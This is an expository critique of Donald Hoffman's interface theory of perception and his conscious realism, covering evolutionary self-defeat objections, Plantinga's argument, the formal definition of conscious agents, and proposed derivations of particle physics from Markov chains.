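Hoffman rejects the charge that his theory makes science impossible, replying that scientists can work as they did before. They propose a structure for the world W and a perceptual map P, work out what they should observe, and check whether they observe it. This method does not require P to be veridical.

Suppose the creature searching for water becomes a scientist and watches a pool during a storm. The table shows what it should see under each of three theories.

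| Theory | Colours the creature should see |
|---|---|
| The water keeps rising, and colours follow the amount | Red, yellow, green, blue |
| The water keeps rising, and colours follow the payoff | Red, yellow, green, blue, green, yellow, red |
| The water rises and then drains away, and colours follow the amount | Red, yellow, green, blue, green, yellow, red |

If the creature sees seven colours in that order, it can reject the theory in the first row. Its percepts may not preserve the order of the amounts, but it has still used them to test a claim about the world and its own eyes. Hoffman is right that science can work even if percepts are not veridical.

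But the creature can't choose between the other two theories by watching the pool. In one, it has an interface and the world is simple, and in the other, its perception is veridical and the world is more complicated. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash accept that countless theories fit any set of data and consider this a normal part of science. Hoffman then needs a reason to believe that our own perception is an interface. His reason is evolution, and the evidence for evolution also consists of percepts that we can interpret in more than one way.

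Hoffman's answer to another objection makes the problem worse. In his 2018 handbook chapter, he considers how we could land a spacecraft on Mars so precisely if our senses didn't give us a fairly accurate model of reality. He replies that, by the Invention of Symmetry theorem, such success "entails absolutely nothing about the nature of objective reality", except that it has at least a certain number of states.

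Evolutionary theory has also made successful predictions. Neil Shubin and his colleagues looked for a fossil between fish and land animals in Arctic rocks about 375 million years old, because the theory led them to expect one of that age. In 2004 they found *Tiktaalik*, a fish with limb-like fins. If the Mars landing is no evidence that the world contains planets, this discovery is no evidence that it contains a process of natural selection. Hoffman can't dismiss successful prediction as evidence for space and also rely on it as evidence for evolution.

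### Kicking away the ladder

Hoffman's main reply is that he needs only what he calls the algorithmic core of evolutionary theory, also known as universal Darwinism, which consists of variation, selection and retention. Anything that makes slightly varying copies of itself, some of which do better than others, will evolve, whether or not it has DNA. Biologists discovered this core by studying organisms, but Hoffman thinks we can now use it to find which parts of the theory are superfluous, and he argues that the existence of physical objects is one of them. He compares theories to ladders that we sometimes kick away after climbing them. He concludes that even DNA doesn't exist when nobody perceives it.

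Hoffman borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's description of Darwin's idea as a "universal acid" that eats through traditional concepts. Tallis answers that in Hoffman's hands "the acid ends up eating itself." Allan says that without organisms, DNA and food, evolution is a process without a subject. Allan's objection is too quick, because the subject of universal Darwinism is whatever makes the copies, and selection also worked on the strings of numbers that served as genes for Mark's robots.

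Allan himself shows how Hoffman could translate some biology into these terms. Harmless snakes often have the markings of poisonous ones, and Hoffman's critics ask how the markings could be useful if there is no real snake to imitate. Allan suggests that the harmless snake copies the percept that a poisonous snake produces in a predator, much as a player in a virtual world might copy another player's avatar. The translation works because there is a real player behind each avatar, and for snakes, too, something in the world must reproduce more often when it produces the right percept.

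Jeffrey Bagwell's *Eliminativism and Evolutionary Debunking* (2021) discusses philosophers who deny that trees exist and say we believe in them only because the belief helped our ancestors. It argues that this position defeats itself, because evolutionary biology depends on our beliefs about objects. These philosophers might restate the biology without mentioning organisms, for instance as a theory about arrangements of particles. But very different arrangements can play the same biological role. Squid and humans evolved image-focusing eyes separately, and evolutionary theory can explain both by the usefulness of such eyes. A theory that mentions only particles has to treat each arrangement separately or become much more complicated. Bagwell's dissertation, *Ordinary Object Beliefs and Scientific Theory*, concludes that we should believe in some composite objects because our best sciences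 can't do without them.

Hoffman doesn't have this difficulty in the same form, because he gives up particles too and relies on a theory that is more general than biology. Bagwell (2023), in *Debunking interface theory*, argues that his case is self-defeating all the same, and that the appeal to universal Darwinism leads to "a fatal dilemma". It is hard to see how Hoffman could avoid one when we ask why we should believe that variation, selection and retention produced *our* senses:

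- If the reason is fossils, DNA and breeding experiments, our percepts must show us some real relations, such as which things descend from which and which leave more copies. Hoffman then has to give up the claim that they preserve nothing beyond probabilities.
- If we leave out that evidence, universal Darwinism tells us only what happens to things that copy themselves with variation. It doesn't tell us that we are such things.

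Hoffman would do better to accept that, if he relies on the evidence, our percepts are accurate about a few relations, as nested folder icons are. His formal definition of a strict interface strategy allows this. But the theory would be less radical, and he would have to explain why perception is right about descent but wrong about space.

*Perception, Evolution, and the Explanatory Scope of Scientific Theories* replies directly to Bagwell and rejects his assumption that the mathematics of a theory can't "dethrone its fundamental concepts". Hoffman makes the same point for general readers in *There will never be a theory of everything*, arguing that every theory starts from assumptions and that scientists expect to replace it with a deeper one.

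The history of physics supports this up to a point. Newton's theory implies that the other planets should turn Mercury's orbit by about 532 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but it actually turns by about 575. Astronomers thus used Newton's theory to find a fault in it, without any paradox. Einstein's general relativity accounts for the missing 43 arcseconds and does away with Newton's force of gravity. But it explains why Newton's calculation was so nearly right, and the observations of Mercury are still good evidence. Physicists could give up Newton's theory because they had a better one that kept the evidence.

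Hoffman accepts that a new theory must account for ordinary evolution. He hopes to develop a theory of evolution among conscious agents, which he thinks make up the world, and to show that it would look like ordinary evolution through the human interface. If he succeeds, fossils and DNA will count as evidence again, in a new form. Until then, the claim that DNA doesn't exist unperceived removes the evidence for natural selection without replacing it.

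### Plantinga's argument and a conditional conclusion

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga has argued since the 1990s that it is irrational to accept both evolution and naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. Selection rewards useful behaviour, and he thinks that false beliefs could produce useful behaviour just as well as true ones. If a creature has 100 independent beliefs, each as likely to be false as true, the probability that at least 75 are true is about three in ten million. Plantinga concludes that, given naturalism and evolution, the probability that our minds are reliable is low or impossible to know. Anyone who accepts both and sees this has a reason to doubt all their beliefs, including those two.

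Plantinga's argument resembles Hoffman's, and critics can object to both that true beliefs and percepts usually guide behaviour better than false ones. But Plantinga concludes that the combination of naturalism and evolution defeats itself, so he doesn't have to rely on that combination. He can accept evolution and add that God guided it. His doubt also covers every kind of belief, whereas Hoffman exempts logic and mathematics so that he can trust his own proofs.

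Hoffman could likewise argue that if natural selection shaped our senses as biologists describe, our percepts probably don't preserve the world's structure, so nobody can consistently believe in both textbook evolution and accurate perception. His handbook chapter comes close to this argument when he asks whether we can use the theory of evolution to find out if our perceptions reflect reality, and notes that a theory that could only ever imply that they do would be no help. The self-defeat objection has no force against this conditional argument, because making the argument doesn't require believing that evolution occurred.

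The conditional argument doesn't settle which belief to give up, though. We could reject evolution, accurate perception, or the models that imply the two conflict. The evidence for evolution is far stronger than the case for treating all payoff functions as equally likely, so a biologist who saw the conflict would have good reason to reject the models. Allan adds that physical objects might exist even if our percepts are non-veridical. To conclude that there are no unperceived snakes, neurons or suns, Hoffman has to assert that evolution did shape our senses, but that conclusion removes the evidence he needs for the assertion.

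## What does Hoffman think lies behind the interface?

Hoffman believes that something real remains when nobody is looking at a snake, a neuron or the Sun. The interface theory leaves open the question of what this is, because it assumes only that the states of the world W have probabilities. In *Interfacing consciousness*, Prentner and Hoffman (2024) answer the question with conscious realism, the hypothesis that W consists entirely of conscious agents that affect one another's experiences.

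### Two separate theories

Hoffman, Prakash and Prentner (2023), in *Fusions of Consciousness*, call the interface theory and the theory of conscious agents "distinct theories", and add that someone might accept either without the other. If our percepts were an interface to an enormous unconscious computer, the interface theory would be true and conscious realism false. If the world consisted of minds, and each mind's percepts preserved the structure of the other minds, the reverse would hold.

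Hoffman and colleagues write that we can't learn from evolution what lies beyond the interface, so "we must take a leap". The evolutionary argument could at most rule out the rival view that the objective world (W) consists of the objects we see.

In public, Hoffman tends not to separate the interface theory from conscious realism. In May 2026 he told Dimitropoulos (2026), in *You’re an ‘Avatar in a VR Game,’ Scientist Claims*, that "my body is just an avatar in a VR game" and that the true self is "nowhere in the game". Of the two theories, only conscious realism includes the player that an avatar needs. In the same interview he put the probability that we see a tree because there really is a tree at "exactly 0 percent". He was more careful in 2014, when he and Prakash wrote that some of our perceptions might be accurate, just as a lottery ticket might win.

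### The definition of a conscious agent

Alan Turing defined a simple formal machine and conjectured that it could compute anything computable. In *Objects of consciousness*, Hoffman and Prakash (2014) hope to do the same for consciousness, conjecturing that systems of conscious agents can represent every property of consciousness. A conscious agent has the same six components as the perceiving agent in the perception-decision-action loop: experiences X, actions G, the mappings P (perception), D (decision) and A (action), and a counter N. In a conscious agent, however, X stands for conscious experiences.

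P, D and A are Markov kernels, which in simple cases are tables of probabilities where each row adds up to one. Hoffman and Prakash interpret the probabilities in D as the agent's free choices. They leave goals and a self out of the definition because they expect to build these from networks of agents.

Later versions of the definition differ slightly. The 2023 version adds W and drops the counter. A draft white paper from the Trace Institute, whose members work on the theory, uses only a space of experiences and one kernel.

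### Replacing the world with other agents

An agent acts, something happens in W, and the agent has a new experience. Another agent can do what W does here. Hoffman and Prakash connect two agents by making each one's actions the source of the other's experiences:

P₁ = A₂ and P₂ = A₁

The agents' counters also run in step. Neither agent then needs any further world.

In the simplest example, there are two agents, and each agent's experience and action can be either 0 or 1. Each agent's action copies its own last experience, and each agent's experience copies the other's last action. At the start, agent 2's action is 1, while agent 1's action and both agents' experiences are 0.

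| Step | Agent 1 experiences | Agent 1 does | Agent 2 experiences | Agent 2 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 1 travels round the pair and returns after four steps. The pair has 16 possible states, which form six cycles of one, two or four steps. If agent 1 does the opposite of what it experiences, the 16 states form two cycles of eight steps.

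*Conscious agent networks* (Fields, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) uses larger networks of agents to represent perceptual and cognitive processes. These networks can carry out any computation, so they can imitate any world that a computer can simulate. Our experience therefore can't rule out conscious realism, but it can't rule out an unconscious world either, because a computer can also simulate a network of agents.

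Allan asks what stops him from falling out of the sky when nobody on his flight is looking at the wings. Berkeley held that God keeps unperceived things in existence, and Allan thinks Hoffman has no substitute for God. But Hoffman does have one, because conscious agents exist whether or not anyone perceives them and can go on affecting the passengers. He doesn't have an explanation of why these agents should behave so exactly like a pair of wings.

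### Can minds add up to a mind?

If simple agents are basic, a person must be a combination of them. William James argued in 1890 that such a combination is impossible, because a hundred feelings packed together are still a hundred separate feelings. Hoffman and Prakash prove that two joined agents satisfy the definition of a conscious agent. The combined agent's experiences are pairs of the original agents' experiences, so if one agent sees only brightness and the other only hue, the combined agent sees hues of varying brightness.

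One reader of a draft objected that the pair is just two agents deciding side by side. Hoffman and Prakash replied that feedback links the agents' decisions in the long run. In the example with eight-step cycles, they calculate that the pair has two bits of information beyond what the separate agents have.

This shows that the pair fits the definition, but not that it has an experience of its own. The definition is easy to satisfy, since Hoffman and colleagues accept that even two agents that don't interact count as one agent. You and a stranger in another city would then make up a third conscious agent, the result James found incredible.

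The 2023 paper adds a process called fusion. Suppose an agent that can experience only red combines with one that can experience only green, forming an agent that can experience both. If red follows red 70% of the time and also follows green 70% of the time, the next experience doesn't depend on the present one, and the two rows of the agent's table of transition probabilities are identical. Hoffman and colleagues propose that the original agents have then fused into a simpler agent with a single new quale. But identical rows mean only that the sequence has no memory. Flips of a biased coin can have the same table, and heads and tails don't merge into something new.

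### Experience as the starting point

Hoffman starts with qualia and tries to explain matter, the reverse of the physicalist approach. He complains that no physicalist theory can explain why some brain activity must be the taste of vanilla rather than chocolate, but his own theory can't explain this either. He and his colleagues suggest that we may have to stipulate experience, and that if so we should stipulate nothing else.

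Their theory is economical because it needs one basic kind of thing, while dualism needs two. However, its qualia are only labelled points in X. By Hoffman's own scrambling theorem, swapping red and green need not change an agent's behaviour, so the formalism doesn't explain why a particular experience is red.

In conscious realism, qualia are symbols that agents use to represent the properties and interactions of other agents. Hoffman and Prakash also count space-time and objects among these symbols. The red of a tomato would stand for something that other agents are doing. Some symbols are more informative than others. We can see from a friend's face whether she is happy or sad, but we learn almost nothing from a rock about the agents behind it. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the distinction we draw between conscious and unconscious objects comes from the limits of our interface.

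Conscious realism also removes an old reason for thinking that percepts can't resemble their causes. Berkeley held that an idea can resemble only another idea, but in conscious realism the causes of our ideas are minds that have ideas of their own.

### From agents to particles

If agents are all there is, physics has to follow from them. Hoffman takes encouragement from the many physicists who expect spacetime to emerge from something deeper. One reason is that to see smaller things we need light of shorter wavelength, which has more energy. At around 10⁻³³ centimetres, the energy would create a black hole that swallowed whatever we were trying to see, so smaller distances have no operational meaning. But even if spacetime is emergent, it need not depend on perceivers. Temperature emerges from the motion of molecules, whether or not anyone perceives it.

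Hoffman and Prakash made their first attempt to derive a particle in 2014. When a system of agents settles into a cycle of d steps, a theorem about Markov chains gives functions built from terms of this form:

cis(2πδ/d − 2πn/d)

Here δ is the position in the cycle, n counts the steps, and cis θ is short for cos θ + i sin θ. The quantum wave of a free particle has terms of the form:

cis(2πx/λ − 2πt/T)

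where x is place, t is time, λ is the wavelength and T is the period. Hoffman and Prakash therefore identify δ with place, n with time, and d with both the wavelength and the period. The particle's momentum is then h/d and its energy hc/d, where h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light.

The theorem is sound, but it applies to anything that cycles. For example, a traffic light with three phases has a "wave function" with d = 3. The constants h and c come from physics, not from the agents. Because wavelength and period are equal, the match also works only for massless particles, which all travel at the same speed.

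The 2023 paper uses recent work on particle collisions. Physicists can calculate some collisions from the volume of a geometric object called the amplituhedron, without describing a process in spacetime. Lists of numbers called decorated permutations encode much of the relevant structure, and Hoffman and colleagues found a rule that assigns such a list to any Markov chain. Suppose a chain has four states and moves either between 1 and 3 or between 2 and 4. To apply the rule, you count forward from each state until you have reached every other state in its group. If you pass 4, you keep counting, so state 1 becomes 5 and state 2 becomes 6. This gives the list 3, 4, 5, 6, for which physicists have a scattering diagram.

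The rule is a real mathematical result, but it discards nearly everything about the agents. It assigns the same list to a two-state chain that switches 1% of the time as to one that switches 99% of the time. Hoffman and colleagues note that a version of the rule works for any graph, which would include a map of one-way streets. They offer the link between agents and particles as a conjecture.

Hoffman and his co-authors went further in *Traces of Consciousness* (2024), which defines observation as attention to some of a chain's states. Suppose that red follows red 20% of the time and blue follows red 50% of the time, and that 4/9 of the departures from blue lead to red. Someone who ignores blue will see red follow red with probability 0.2 + 0.5 × 4/9, or about 42%. The smaller chain is called a trace of the larger one, and one agent observes another if its chain of experiences is a trace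 of the other's. The paper contains proofs that this relation orders Markov chains consistently. The links to physics are proposals:

| Property of a particle | Proposed counterpart |
|---|---|
| Momentum | The number of stages in the chain's cycle |
| Mass | The entropy rate, or how unpredictable each next state is |
| Spin | The determinant of the probability table |
| Speed | How quickly the chain gets from one state to another and back |

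If we accept these matches, massless particles get spin 1, as photons have, because a chain that circulates through all its states with no unpredictability has a determinant of 1 or −1. But determinants can take any value between −1 and 1, so Hoffman and his co-authors assign spin 0 to a determinant of zero, spin 1 to 1 or −1, and spin ½ to everything else. Nothing about agents requires this rule, and it can't produce the spin of 2 that physicists expect of the graviton. Mass is also a problem, because a mass of about 1,834 units, roughly the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, requires about 10⁵⁵² states, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ particles.

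Hoffman and his co-authors write that if their theory couldn't explain any specific process in spacetime, it would be fair to ask, "Why claim you have a theory?" They plan to test whether traces of one large chain can reproduce the measured momentum of quarks and gluons inside the proton. The papers of 2014, 2023 and 2024 don't derive any measured quantity from agents alone. Hoffman (2025), in *Consciousness And Its Spacetime Headset*, describes spacetime as one of many headsets through which consciousness explores itself. In the 2026 interview he called the geometric structures a clue and said "nobody yet knows what they really are."

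### Do objects have properties when nobody looks?

Hoffman and Prakash predict that physical objects have no causal powers, and that they have no position, momentum or other dynamical properties when nobody observes them. They draw both predictions from the claim that evolution shaped our perceptions, and neither depends on conscious realism.

Hoffman and his colleagues cite violations of Bell's inequalities as evidence for the claim about properties. They also say that quantum physics has refuted "non-contextual realism", the view that a measurement reveals a value that was already there, whatever else we measure alongside it.

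Asher Peres and David Mermin devised a simple argument against this view in 1990. They arranged nine measurements on a pair of particles in a three-by-three grid, each with a result of +1 or −1. We can make the three measurements in any row or column together. Quantum theory predicts that the three results multiply to +1 in every row and in the first two columns, but to −1 in the last column. No nine fixed numbers can do this, because the product of all nine would have to be +1 when multiplied row by row and −1 when multiplied column by column. Experiments agree with quantum theory.

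So at least some results aren't fixed values that any measurement would reveal. They may instead depend on how the apparatus is arranged, as spin does in the pilot-wave theory, where particles always have positions. The experiments therefore don't show that unobserved objects have no properties.

They also don't link observation to consciousness. Werner Heisenberg, whom Hoffman and his co-authors quote in 2024, held that the observer can be an apparatus or a person. Every result must eventually reach a person, so no experiment can compare detectors that someone checks with detectors that nobody ever checks. Hoffman and Prakash call their predictions part of the standard interpretation of quantum theory. If so, the predictions' success doesn't favour the interface theory over that interpretation.

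The prediction about causal powers is harder to test. When researchers use a magnetic pulse to inhibit area V4 on one side of a person's brain, colour disappears from the opposite half of the visual field. Hoffman and colleagues compare this with virtual tennis, in which a racket seems to drive the ball although a computer controls the ball's movement. On their view, the magnet and V4 are icons, and something behind them changes the person's experience. This account predicts the same results as ordinary neuroscience, so brain experiments can't distinguish the two.

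### Why should the world be conscious?

Even if percepts resemble nothing in the world, it doesn't follow that the world is made of minds. Hoffman chooses minds mainly because physicalists have failed to explain experience. That failure is a fair reason to explore another starting point, but it isn't evidence for a particular rival, especially one that assumes experience instead of explaining it.

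Critics have also objected that the definition of a conscious agent fits unconscious things. A thermostat, for example, has two inputs, cold and warm, and two actions, heating and not heating, and its kernels are easy to write down. Hoffman and Prakash answered that we can use integers to count both apples and oranges. A critic replied that this is why the integers aren't a theory of apples. Hoffman and Prakash then pointed out that physicists use the group SU(3) to describe two different properties of quarks, and that one space of colours could describe both a person's experiences and a robot's unconscious judgements.

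A formalism can have several uses. But thermostats fit the definition, so either they are conscious or consciousness requires something the definition omits. The derivations of physics have the same problem. A successful test on the proton would be evidence that a Markov chain lies behind the proton, whether or not the chain's states were experiences. A defender could say that experience is the only thing whose inner nature we know directly, so it is our best guess about the nature of everything else. This is a serious philosophical argument, but it doesn't depend on evolution or the proton test.

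The philosopher Philip Goff raised a different objection. We evolved to read other people's feelings from their faces, so if evolution makes our senses untrustworthy, we should also distrust our belief in other minds. Hoffman and colleagues reply that conscious realism is a separate proposal and doesn't rest on that evolved capacity. This is a good answer, but it means the proposal needs other support. They add that thinking of others as zombies, who behave like us but feel nothing, would probably harm our survival. This doesn't help, because Hoffman himself argues that useful perceptions need not be true.

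Conscious realism also complicates the evolutionary argument, which critics already say undermines its own evidence. In 2014 Hoffman and Prakash planned a theory of evolution in which conscious agents compete for information. In 2023 Hoffman and colleagues asked whether the agents might have no limited resources and no competition, which would make evolution an artefact of our interface. Hoffman would then have to explain why a world without competition looks to us like one in which natural selection shaped our senses.
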